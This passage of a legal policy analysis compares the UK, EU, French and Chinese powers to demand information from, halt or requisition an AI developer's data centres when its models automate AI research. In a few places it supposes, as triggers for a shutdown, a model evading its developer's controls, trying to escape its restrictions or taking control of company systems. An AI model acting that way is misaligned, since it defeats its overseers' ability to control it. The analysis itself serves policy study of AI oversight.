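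Slow procedure is a concern mainly for general rules, such as one setting the level of automation at which a company needs a licence. Officials can give orders to individual companies much faster, as Commerce did in June. Congress could also set the first threshold in the law itself. Once a licence requirement was in force, court delays would usually favour the government, because a developer without a licence would have to wait for the ruling before it could start.

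## United Kingdom powers

Unlike an American president, British ministers can write temporary laws. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Suppose the developer's foreign site, with its 50,000 chips, is in Britain. Ministers could easily find a power broad enough to halt the site, but they might struggle to show that the warning met the conditions for using it.

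### Emergency regulations

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare means loss of life, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel.

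Ministers must satisfy three conditions before making regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it, and the need must be urgent. Each measure must also be proportionate to the aspect it addresses. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

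The regulations can prohibit travel or other specified activities, suspend other laws, and allow property to be requisitioned, confiscated or destroyed "with or without compensation". They cannot ban strikes, conscript people or amend the Human Rights Act. Any new offence can carry at most three months in prison, which would do little to deter a large company, but the regulations could also authorise officials to enter a data centre and switch it off.

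Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses have approved them, and in any case after thirty days, though ministers can then make new ones. A sixty-day halt would therefore need at least two sets of regulations, each approved by Parliament. Either House can end the regulations by not approving them, whereas Congress usually has to override a veto to end an American emergency. A government with a secure majority in the Commons would face less risk of Parliament refusing approval.

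### Whether a warning is enough

Ministers would have to rely on the part of the definition of an emergency that covers threats to human welfare, because the security part covers only war and terrorism. A situation can be an emergency if it "threatens" serious damage, even if nobody has been hurt yet, so ministers could argue that the automated research already happening is itself the emergency.

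The government would still have to connect the research to one of the listed harms. That would be fairly easy if tests showed that the model could disable power grids and was evading its developer's controls. If officials knew only that it was doing research ten times as fast as people, they would need evidence about what its successors might do and how soon. The list does not include a general fear of losing control of AI or economic disruption as such.

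No government made emergency regulations under the 2004 Act in its first twenty years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ministers instead used a 1984 public health law and the Coronavirus Act 2020. In March 2020 Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that ministers had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the 2004 Act. A developer could make the same argument about a danger level defined in advance, but the Act's definition of an emergency does not require surprise. Advance knowledge seems more relevant to whether the need for regulations is urgent, since a judge could ask why ministers had not asked Parliament for an ordinary law while they had time.

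### Courts and compensation

A developer could ask the High Court to review the regulations, and the court could quash them if ministers had exceeded their powers under the Act or violated human rights. The government's 2003 draft of the Act would have treated regulations as Acts of Parliament, so that courts could not strike them down on human rights grounds. Ministers dropped that idea after a parliamentary committee criticised it.

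The government may still have to compensate owners despite the words "with or without compensation". The Human Rights Act protects companies' possessions as well as people's, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that a state that takes property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. Courts are more lenient about restrictions on use. They ask whether the state has struck a fair balance between the owner's interests and the public's, and compensation is only one factor. As in America, the government would therefore be more likely to owe money for taking the chips temporarily than for ordering their owners to stop using them.

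Older cases show that courts can protect owners and that Parliament can override the courts. In 1916 the War Office took over a London hotel, De Keyser's, for military staff and claimed that the Crown's ancient powers let it do so without owing compensation. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in 1920 that the government had to follow the statute on the subject, which provided for compensation. For the same reason, ministers probably could not avoid the 2004 Act's safeguards by claiming an unwritten power to seize a data centre.

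In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations to keep them from the Japanese army, much as American forces did at Manila. The House of Lords ruled in 1964 that the company was entitled to compensation, whereas the American companies had lost their claim. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which cancelled the right retroactively. Parliament could in principle do the same to a developer that won its case against ministers, though a retroactive law would now face a human rights challenge.

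### When ownership or control changes

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine acquisitions that may endanger national security. It applies when someone gains control of a company, for example by raising a shareholding above 25%, or gains material influence over its policy. It also applies when someone acquires a right to use an asset or to direct how others use it. Assets include land, equipment and valuable information such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. Buyers must notify the government before completing many acquisitions of companies in listed sensitive fields, including AI.

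Ministers can "call in" other acquisitions for up to five years afterwards, provided they act within six months of learning about them. During the review, they can issue an interim order to prevent actions that would undermine it. A final order can block a deal, reverse it or attach conditions, such as limits on who may see technical information. Ministers must consider the order necessary and proportionate to deal with the risk.

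In July 2022, ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. That November they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell at least 86% of a semiconductor factory in Newport, Wales. Companies have no automatic right to compensation for such orders, although the government may provide financial assistance with the Treasury's consent.

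Research inside one company normally involves no acquisition. If the developer trains a successor model on its own chips, it owns the model from the start, and nobody else gains control of anything.

The foreign site might be an exception. If the developer had bought the site or its chips recently, ministers could call in that purchase for review. They might also act if the American parent licensed the model weights to a separate British subsidiary, because the subsidiary would gain a right to use them. The review can take 30 working days, plus another 45 if extended, so an interim order might keep the weights unused for about fifteen weeks. But ministers would need to show that they suspected a risk from the acquisition itself. They could argue that the British site would be harmless without the weights, though this argument is stronger for a newly licensed model than for one the subsidiary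 had trained itself.

### Directions under the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers a more targeted power. It would update the 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services to protect their networks, and extend them to data centres, which the communications regulator Ofcom would oversee. The rules would apply to data centres with a computing load of at least one megawatt if they serve other companies, or at least ten megawatts if they serve only their owner. The developer's British site would exceed both thresholds, since 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips alone can draw about 35 megawatts. The AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the rules on critical suppliers would cover some smaller sites that serve essential services (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)).

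Clause 43 lets the technology secretary give a regulated company a direction if someone has compromised its network and information systems, or threatens to, and this creates a risk to national security. The direction must be necessary and proportionate. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), which reproduces the committee debate, it can require the company to remove, disable or modify equipment, and the list is deliberately open-ended. Narayan gave the example of ordering an energy company to remove a hostile state's hackers from its network, and admitted that the government currently lacks this power. A direction would override the company's other regulatory duties, including any duty to report the problem.

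Ministers could skip consultation and withhold their reasons on national security grounds. They would normally lay the direction before Parliament, but could keep it secret for the same reason. The Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer asked how MPs could scrutinise a direction they did not know existed, and wanted ministers to report it to Parliament's intelligence committee. Narayan said that general parliamentary scrutiny was the best mechanism, but did not really explain how it would work for a secret direction.

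On June 16, Narayan told MPs that a direction could require a company to "cease using and isolate an AI model" (Hansard, 2026). This is the clearest British statement of a power resembling order B, but the power depends on a compromise or the threat of one, and a model doing the research its developer assigned has not compromised anything. Ministers could instead point to the risk that spies would break in and steal the weights, or that the model would take control of the company's systems. As under American sanctions law, the risk of theft would support order C more readily than a halt. The risk of the model taking control could support a halt if tests had shown it trying to escape its restrictions.

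### The proposed last-resort powers

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted a more explicit power. His amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), would have let the government make regulations allowing ministers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that eleven MPs and Control AI, a group campaigning for stricter regulation, supported it.

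Under *Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026), to use the power the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of a relevant network, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". This term means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

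Data centres used to train or run AI would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep secure communication channels with the government and hold regular emergency exercises. An order to stop is of little use if nobody at the site knows how to carry it out safely, and most emergency laws do not address this problem. Failing to meet the requirements would have been an offence, and ministers who suspected one could have closed premises or turned systems off themselves.

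Ministers would have had to report a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and seek a debate in both Houses. An operator could have applied to the High Court, which could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements and ordered compensation. Sobel told MPs that any operator served with a direction would have this right, but the amendment's text mentions it only where ministers use their enforcement powers. Even without it, an operator could probably have sought ordinary judicial review. The amendment set no maximum length for a shutdown. Operators would have had to report the incident and adopt safeguards before restarting.

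Andrea Miotti, the head of Control AI, said the amendment would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The wording does not support that for a company working in secret, because it covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the country or to essential services. The model in the test case is available to neither and has caused no compromise. NC12 would therefore have prepared the British site for a shutdown without giving ministers the power to order one.

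Narayan said he shared Sobel's concerns but pointed to the bill's existing power of direction. Sobel did not press the amendment, NC12, to a vote, and the Commons passed the bill without it the same day.

### Why AI developers were left out

When MPs asked to add food suppliers and retailers to the bill, Narayan said its scope was limited because it should cover essential services whose failure could threaten life and for which people have few alternatives. That test would also exclude an AI laboratory, since stopping a training run does not cut off anyone's water or electricity. He also argued for rules that do not single out particular technologies. This reasoning makes sense if the aim is to keep services running, but it does not address the danger of a developer's systems becoming too capable.

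In August, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed widening the bill by adding any "AI product or service" to the regulated digital services, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). They did so partly to find out whether the bill already covered AI models. The amendment might still not have covered a model that only its developer could use. The government proposed a separate power to give directions about vendors.

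The government's position began to shift in September. On September 4, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Three days later, Kelly (2026) described peers' calls for an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. On October 12, Narayan announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the country could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks.

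The government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The difference matters in the test case, where there has been no incident. The government planned to consult industry and make further regulations, so the power would not be usable as soon as the bill became law. The bill had passed the Commons and reached committee stage in the Lords in September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and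 was still open to amendment in October.

### Orders against the British site

Order A, the demand for information, is harder in Britain than in the United States. Emergency regulations could require the developer to hand over its records, but ministers would first have to show that an emergency existed, and they might need the records to do so. The 2021 Act lets them demand information when deciding whether to examine an acquisition, but that power would not justify a general inquiry into the pace of research. The cyber bill's information powers mainly concern network security. The AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, could analyse the evidence, but someone would have to obtain it first. The best records are also likely to be at the company's American offices.

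The 2004 Act gives ministers their strongest existing power for order B. Regulations could forbid the site to train the successor or run the existing model, and ministers would not need a strained reading of a word such as "allocate" to justify a halt. The dispute would be about whether the emergency was real and the halt proportionate. The developer could point out that its 100,000 American chips would keep running, so stopping the other 50,000 would only slow the research. Ministers would have a stronger case if the US government was halting the American sites at the same time, or if the danger was that the model would escape from the British site.

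Order D would also have to rest on the 2004 Act. The 2021 Act deals with risks from acquisitions and the cyber bill with the security of the company's systems, so neither seems suited to this order. Under the 2004 Act, ministers could requisition the chips for safety tests if the tests were necessary to control the emergency, but not to build a national computing reserve. Borrowing all 50,000 chips for thirty days would take 36 million chip-hours, worth about $106 million at the November rental price of $2.95 an hour.

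## European Union powers

The European Union can fine an AI developer a share of its worldwide revenue, but it has no police force to close a data centre and no general power to declare an emergency. Its treaties leave national security to the 27 member states. The European Commission, the Union's executive, can act only where a treaty or an EU law authorises it to, and the Council, where national ministers vote, has to approve most emergency measures. If the developer's foreign site, with its 50,000 chips, were in France rather than Britain, either the EU or the French government could issue orders, each under its own law.

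The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI since 2024, generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on developing AI, but it does not affect their national-security powers. France would therefore have to defend a halt to AI development as a national-security measure. It would need to do more than cite national security, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that doing so does not by itself exempt a government from EU law.

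### Documents, evaluations and measures

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the law presumes that a model is among the most capable, and so poses a "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

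Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can begin by demanding the technical records that providers must keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. It must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline.

The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can also run its own tests on a model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the documents are insufficient or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Such an alert is the closest thing in EU law to a warning that AI is automating AI research. The office must consult a board of national representatives before testing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what evaluators may demand, including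 the weights, the source code and access to the machines that host the model. Evaluators can have the same access as the company's staff, and can make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests.

The European Commission's strongest power is to request measures from providers under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act. It can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

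A company that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text applies the 3% maximum to those refusals too. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is far above the fines in the American Defense Production Act.

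The procedure is slow for an emergency. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, Commission officials call informal compliance talks their "first tool of choice", though the Act doesn't require them before a formal demand. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation to expand the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030.

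The 2026 implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. But the Commission also needs preliminary evidence of an infringement, and the developer in the test case has broken no law. The power might also be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions that let it arrange evaluations and fining procedures, and neither mentions interim orders, so a developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that it can already restrict a model under Article 93 and that an interim order only lets it do so sooner.

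The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, it made the AI Office the only supervisor of an AI system when the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The developer's research agents would fit that description, so if the Act covers them, the company would deal with a single regulator, in Brussels. The official consolidated text shows no changes to the fines or to the powers over models.

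### Whether the Act reaches internal use

These powers apply only if the Act covers the developer's model. The Act covers a general-purpose model once its provider places it on the market. Its definition of such models excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before then. The developer would argue that legislators meant to exclude an unreleased model doing research inside the company.

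The best argument against the developer relies on the difference between a model and a system, which is a model together with the software and tools that let it act. The Act applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* (ai-act-law.eu) adds that when a provider builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that automated research practically requires this step, because a model can't run experiments without access to code and computers. On this reading, the existing model entered the market, in the legal sense, when the company's researchers began using it as an agent.

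Recital 97 makes an exception for models used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) interprets this to mean that the exception does not cover them. The developer might not qualify anyway, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats internal use that is essential to a product for others as placing the model on the market. Using a model to design the next commercial model is arguably essential in this sense.

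The developer has a good reply, because a recital explains a law's purpose but cannot override its articles, and the exclusion for research is in an article. If the exclusion applies, the model is not legally a general-purpose model, so it cannot be one with systemic risk. The recital also repeats the exclusion immediately after the sentence about systemic risk.

The dispute is whether "used for research" means research on the model or research that the model carries out. The first meaning makes more sense. Under the second, a company could use its most capable model in its laboratory for years without coming under the Act, while a weaker model that it sold would be covered. Another recital supports the first meaning, because it keeps AI systems used for research under the Act unless they were developed solely for scientific research.

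That separate exemption, for systems and models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development, would matter if the developer built a model only to do AI research. Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled laboratory work from research aimed at a product. By that standard, studying a deliberately flawed model to understand how models go wrong would be scientific, but finding ways to train a better commercial model would not. EU data-protection law would support a broader reading, since it counts privately funded technological development as scientific research. The chemicals comparison seems closer, because the AI Act also contrasts scientific with product-oriented research, but no court has adopted it.

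The successor still in training is more likely to be outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads that exemption as covering the main training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's "lifecycle" starts at the beginning of that run, and providers should notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, even if training has not finished. The two positions are compatible if the early duties apply only to models intended for the European market, which is how the Commission's FAQ describes the duty to notify. A developer that planned to use the successor only internally could then argue that it had no duty to notify the Commission.

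The guidelines offer another basis for regulating the unreleased model, because they treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. If the unreleased model came from the same run as a product already on sale in Europe, the developer could hardly call it a separate research project.

A voluntary code of practice covers internal use more directly. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for evaluations throughout a model's lifecycle. Pistillo notes that the chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and calls for companies to report how they use a model to develop other models. Signatories also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but it cannot extend the Act to a model the Act doesn't cover.

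It is also unsettled whether a model running on French chips is used "in the Union" if everyone using it is in California. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so the developer's case would be weaker if engineers in a Paris office worked with the results. The existing model is probably covered and the successor probably is not, at least until the company starts using it or prepares to sell it in Europe. Only the Court of Justice can decide, since the Commission's guidelines do not bind companies.

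### Laws for shortages and exports

The EU's crisis laws have the same weakness as the American power to allocate resources, because legislators wrote most of them to keep supplies moving. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, lets the Council declare an emergency, for up to six months at a time, when a sudden and unexpected crisis severely disrupts trade or important supplies inside the Union. The Commission can then ask companies to prioritize orders for crisis goods and services, but they can decline.

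Computing services could in principle be listed as crisis services, but a warning that research is going too fast is not a disruption of trade. If a danger level had been set in advance, officials would also find it hard to call the crisis unexpected. The law could help them find computing capacity after an AI-driven cyberattack had interrupted services, but it gives them no way to switch anything off.

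The European Chips Act of 2023 has stronger priority orders. If a severe chip shortage threatens essential sectors, the Council can open a crisis stage, and the Commission can then make certain chip factories fill urgent orders ahead of others. These include factories that accepted the obligation in return for public support. The orders apply to chipmakers, so they would not cover 50,000 chips already running in a data centre. They would also do little to obtain new AI chips, since most of the advanced ones come from Taiwan.

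Like the American export controls, the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation does not restrict what a company does with a model that stays where it is. National authorities issue the licences, and a member state can require one for exporting an unlisted item on public-security grounds. France might use this power to stop the developer from sending weights out of the Union, which would help with order C.

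### Emergency measures by treaty

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is much broader. It lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation", especially when severe difficulties arise in supplying certain products. The Council acts by qualified majority on a Commission proposal, and the European Parliament has no vote.

The Council has used the article often since 2020. In April 2020 it activated an emergency fund created under the article, and the Commission spent part of the money on advance payments to vaccine makers. After Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022, the Council set targets for reducing gas use, capped some electricity producers' revenues and imposed a levy on fossil-fuel companies' surplus profits. It adopted the gas targets 16 days after the Commission proposed them. In October 2022 the Council also adopted a standby framework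 for medical supplies, whose powers stay unused until the Council activates them in a health emergency.

Those measures redistributed money and supplies. A closer precedent for order B came in December 2025, when the Council used Article 122 to prohibit the return of about €210 billion in frozen assets to Russia's central bank. The Council argued that returning the money could cause serious economic harm in the Union. The case shows that ministers are willing to use the article to prohibit an action, and to do so before the harm has happened.

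Using Article 122 to halt AI training would still be a considerable extension of it. The Commission would have to describe the danger as economic, perhaps by showing that a loss of control over AI could disable payment systems or power supplies across several countries. A company could answer that the real purpose was public safety, for which the treaty provides ordinary legislation. The Council would also find it easier to defend a temporary rule for all very large training runs than an order naming one developer. Article 122 could therefore support a halt within a couple of weeks if governments agreed, but it is too slow and uncertain for the first two days.

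### Requisition in France

French law has a more suitable trigger. Under the Defence Code, as Parliament rewrote it in 2023, the Council of Ministers can order a requisition in response to a "current or foreseeable" threat to the population or to activities essential to the life of the nation. It can requisition people and companies as well as goods and services. The measures must be proportionate and end once they are no longer necessary. Because the threat need only be foreseeable, the government could act on the warning before an accident happened. It could also require the data centre's engineers to keep working, which would matter if nobody else knew how to run the site safely.

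Prefects, who represent the state in each department, have a separate power for urgent threats to public order and safety. They can requisition goods, services and staff, and order "any useful measure" until the threat ends. In October 2022 they used this power to make some striking workers at ExxonMobil and TotalEnergies fuel depots return to work.

In France, a company that claims a serious and obvious violation of a fundamental freedom can ask an administrative judge for a ruling within 48 hours. In 2010, a court suspended an order requisitioning workers at the Grandpuits refinery because it covered nearly all of them. The prefect issued a narrower order, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it.

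Compensation is less generous than under the American warehouse and laundry rulings. France pays for losses that are direct, material and certain, but not for the profit a company might have made. When a prefect requisitions a service the company normally sells, the state pays the usual commercial price. A developer that had never rented out its chips might therefore recover only its running costs and the wear on its equipment.

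A government can control a company's decisions without requisitioning the company, as the Netherlands did with the chipmaker Nexperia. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an order under a 1952 law on the availability of goods to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, because it feared the company was moving technology and production capacity abroad. The factories kept running under the order. China then restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, European carmakers ran short, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

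### Orders against the French site

EU law supports Order A, the demand for information, better than it supports the other orders. If the Act covers the existing model, the Commission could demand the company's records and then test the model with the same access as an employee. These powers go further than an American subpoena. If the company denied that the Act covered the model, the Commission could still ask how the company used AI to build the products it sells in Europe. The answer would give officials some of the evidence they needed, but less about the unreleased model.

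Order B is harder because restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the market. The Act's definition of recalling an AI system includes disabling its use, but only for systems that a provider has made available to deployers, the Act's term for users. The power to require risk reduction fits better, particularly since the code of practice treats stopping a model's development or use as a possible response to unacceptable risk. However, the Commission would have to evaluate the model first. If the company kept going, the Commission could only fine it, and a developer that expected the successor model to be worth hundreds of billions might pay the fine.

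France could act within hours. A prefect might order the site to stop computing as a "useful measure", or ministers might requisition the chips and leave them off. Requisition has the same difficulty as American allocation, but the French wording is more favourable because it covers whatever is necessary to counter the threat, which might include keeping the chips from the developer. A judge would probably want specific evidence of danger and a short time limit, especially while the 100,000 American chips kept running.

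French law also provides the strongest basis for order D, the demand for compute. Ministers could requisition all 50,000 chips for safety tests, and the staff to run them. Sixty days of use would be 72 million chip-hours, worth about $212 million at the November rental price of $2.95 an hour, although the payment under French rules might be much smaller. The Commission could get a little compute without a requisition, because it can specify how fast a model must respond and how much work it must handle during an evaluation. The company would have to set aside enough chips to meet those requirements, but only for testing its own model.

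## Chinese state powers to direct or stop AI research

If the Chinese government received the warning, it could act through statutes, informal instructions from regulators, or the Communist Party, which directs both. Statutes constrain officials less in China than in the United States or Europe, because a company has little chance of defeating an important order in court. They still set out who may act, when, and what the state should pay.

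The American developer in the test case would be unlikely to put a site in China, so in this section the developer is a private Chinese company with 100,000 chips at two sites there. The other facts stay the same.

### Emergency law

China's legislature revised the Emergency Response Law in 2024, under a plan to fix gaps that Covid-19 had exposed, according to NPC Observer's *June 2024* (2024). The English text in Lexis China's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024) covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents that "occur abruptly" and cause or may cause serious social harm. The State Council, China's cabinet, directs the response to the most serious emergencies, and local governments handle the rest. Measures must be proportionate, and officials should choose those that least affect people's rights.

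The strongest powers apply only after an accident or a public security incident. The Chinese text compiled by Wei (2024) lets officials respond to an accident by banning the use of equipment, closing premises and suspending business activities that could worsen the harm. After a public security incident, they can control buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a chosen area. Either power would be enough for order B, the halt, if such an event had occurred.

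A local government can also declare an early-warning period when an accident becomes more likely. At the two highest alert levels, it can close places that are vulnerable to the emergency. That wording fits places in danger, such as a school below a failing dam, better than a data centre that is the source of the danger. But the local government can also take any other preventive measure that laws, regulations or rules provide for. Ministries can issue rules, so a ministry might be able to create a power to close the data centre without waiting for the legislature.

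If these measures could not control a grave threat, the State Council or the legislature's Standing Committee could declare a state of emergency. The committee can then write the extraordinary measures itself, so it could create a power to halt AI research. China never formally declared a state of emergency during the pandemic, although it confined whole cities.

### Defence mobilisation

The revised National Defence Mobilisation Law took effect on October 1, 2026. 党建网, a website run under the Party's propaganda department, published the full text in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The Standing Committee decides on mobilisation when there is a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests", and the president then issues the order. If the threat is direct and urgent, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands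 the armed forces, can take the necessary measures at once and report to the committee at the same time.

The phrase "direct threat" was already in the 2010 version of the law, although the Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) interprets it as probably widening the law to cover situations short of war. The new element is "development interests", which a separate law on national defence had included since 2020. A government could describe losing control of a powerful AI system as a threat to security or development, so the trigger is easier to meet than the foreign threat that American sanctions law requires.

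The law's purpose is a bigger obstacle. It defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength, and shutting down a data centre would not do that. Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission in *China’s National Defense Mobilization System* that the system covers emergencies other than war. But Richter and Wang (2025), in *China’s Transition to a War-Oriented National Defense Mobilization System*, describe leaders shifting its focus from emergency response towards war. Using it to stop a civilian experiment would go against that trend.

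China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law is better suited to order D, the demand for compute. The April draft, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (NPC Observer, 2026), let governments requisition private facilities and equipment after mobilisation if state reserves could not meet the need in time. Governments had to return the property afterwards and compensate owners for direct economic losses. The Institute for the Study of War says the final law replaced requisition with expropriation, which implies more permanent control, but the chapter heading in the final law lists both. The draft also allowed "special measures", including controls on information networks and energy supply, that could cut off a data centre. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) reports that the final version requires such measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely.

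### Security, data and export laws

The National Security Law of 2015 is mostly a statement of principles. It requires organisations to help the security agencies, and it provides for security reviews of foreign investment, key technologies and network products. It also lets authorities restrict companies' rights, but only after the state has declared an emergency, war or mobilisation.

The Data Security Law of 2021 provides a better legal basis for a halt because it does not require an incident. It defines data as any electronic or other record of information, and data processing includes storing, using and transmitting it. Training and running a model therefore both count as data processing. If regulators find that some processing carries a relatively large security risk, they can summon the company and require it to remove the danger. The state can also conduct a security review of processing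 that may affect national security, and the result is final. Legislators were thinking of leaks and foreign access to sensitive records, so using the law to stop a training run would stretch its purpose. However, it would stretch the wording much less than American officials would have to stretch "allocate".

The Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025, requires the state to improve its monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but that provision contains no procedure for halting research. An older provision lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region during a major public security incident. Such limits could cut a data centre off from outside networks while its chips kept running. The authorities cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months from July 2009, long before that provision existed.

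The Export Control Law of 2020 is useful mainly for order C, which keeps the weights in place. With the State Council's approval, officials can impose temporary controls for up to two years on goods, technologies or services that are not on the regular control list. Like the American controls, these controls do not restrict domestic research.

The rules written specifically for generative AI do not cover the test case, in which the developer's model has no users outside the company. The Interim Measures of August 2023 require providers whose services to the public could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register, but they exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

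### AI in China's emergency plans

China's government treats AI emergencies more seriously in its planning documents than in its statutes. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026, first posted November 2025) that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security among the areas for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI early warning and emergency response systems. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

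Neither the plan nor the guidelines give officials a new power to close a laboratory. The plan assigns tasks to government bodies, and the guidelines advise service providers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preparation for catastrophic risks during research remains underdeveloped.

As a remedy, the paper proposes requiring frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific precautions if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Chinese emergency management is divided into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The policies would support prevention and early warning by setting the danger levels beforehand and testing for them regularly. For the response phase, the paper suggests suspending access to a critically dangerous model, including access inside the company.

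This would give officials something close to the warning, along with a prepared response. But Zhang and colleagues would enforce it through the existing registration system, which a developer enters only when it offers a service to the public. A company that kept its best model for internal research could stay outside that system unless the government also changed the exemption. The paper's case for building on voluntary promises is also rather weak, because three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and none had done so.

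### Instructions from regulators and the Party

The state exercises much of its control over companies outside these laws. In an "interview", regulators summon a company's executives, criticise its conduct and tell them what to change. Some statutes authorise interviews, but regulators' instructions can go well beyond what the statute mentions. Companies rarely refuse, because the state also controls their licences, their access to stock markets and usually their electricity supply.

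The Party can also discipline executives who are members, and it has committees inside many private firms. The Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator, is both a Party office and a government agency. In 2021, a state-backed fund took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed a director. In July of that year, the Party and the State Council issued a joint document banning for-profit tutoring in school subjects. The ban wiped out most of a large industry before the legislature had passed any law on it.

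To stop a laboratory, a regulator could tell its managers to pause, a Party committee could pass on a decision from higher authorities, or a state-owned power company could disconnect the site. Managers might never receive a document citing a legal basis.

### What officials have done before

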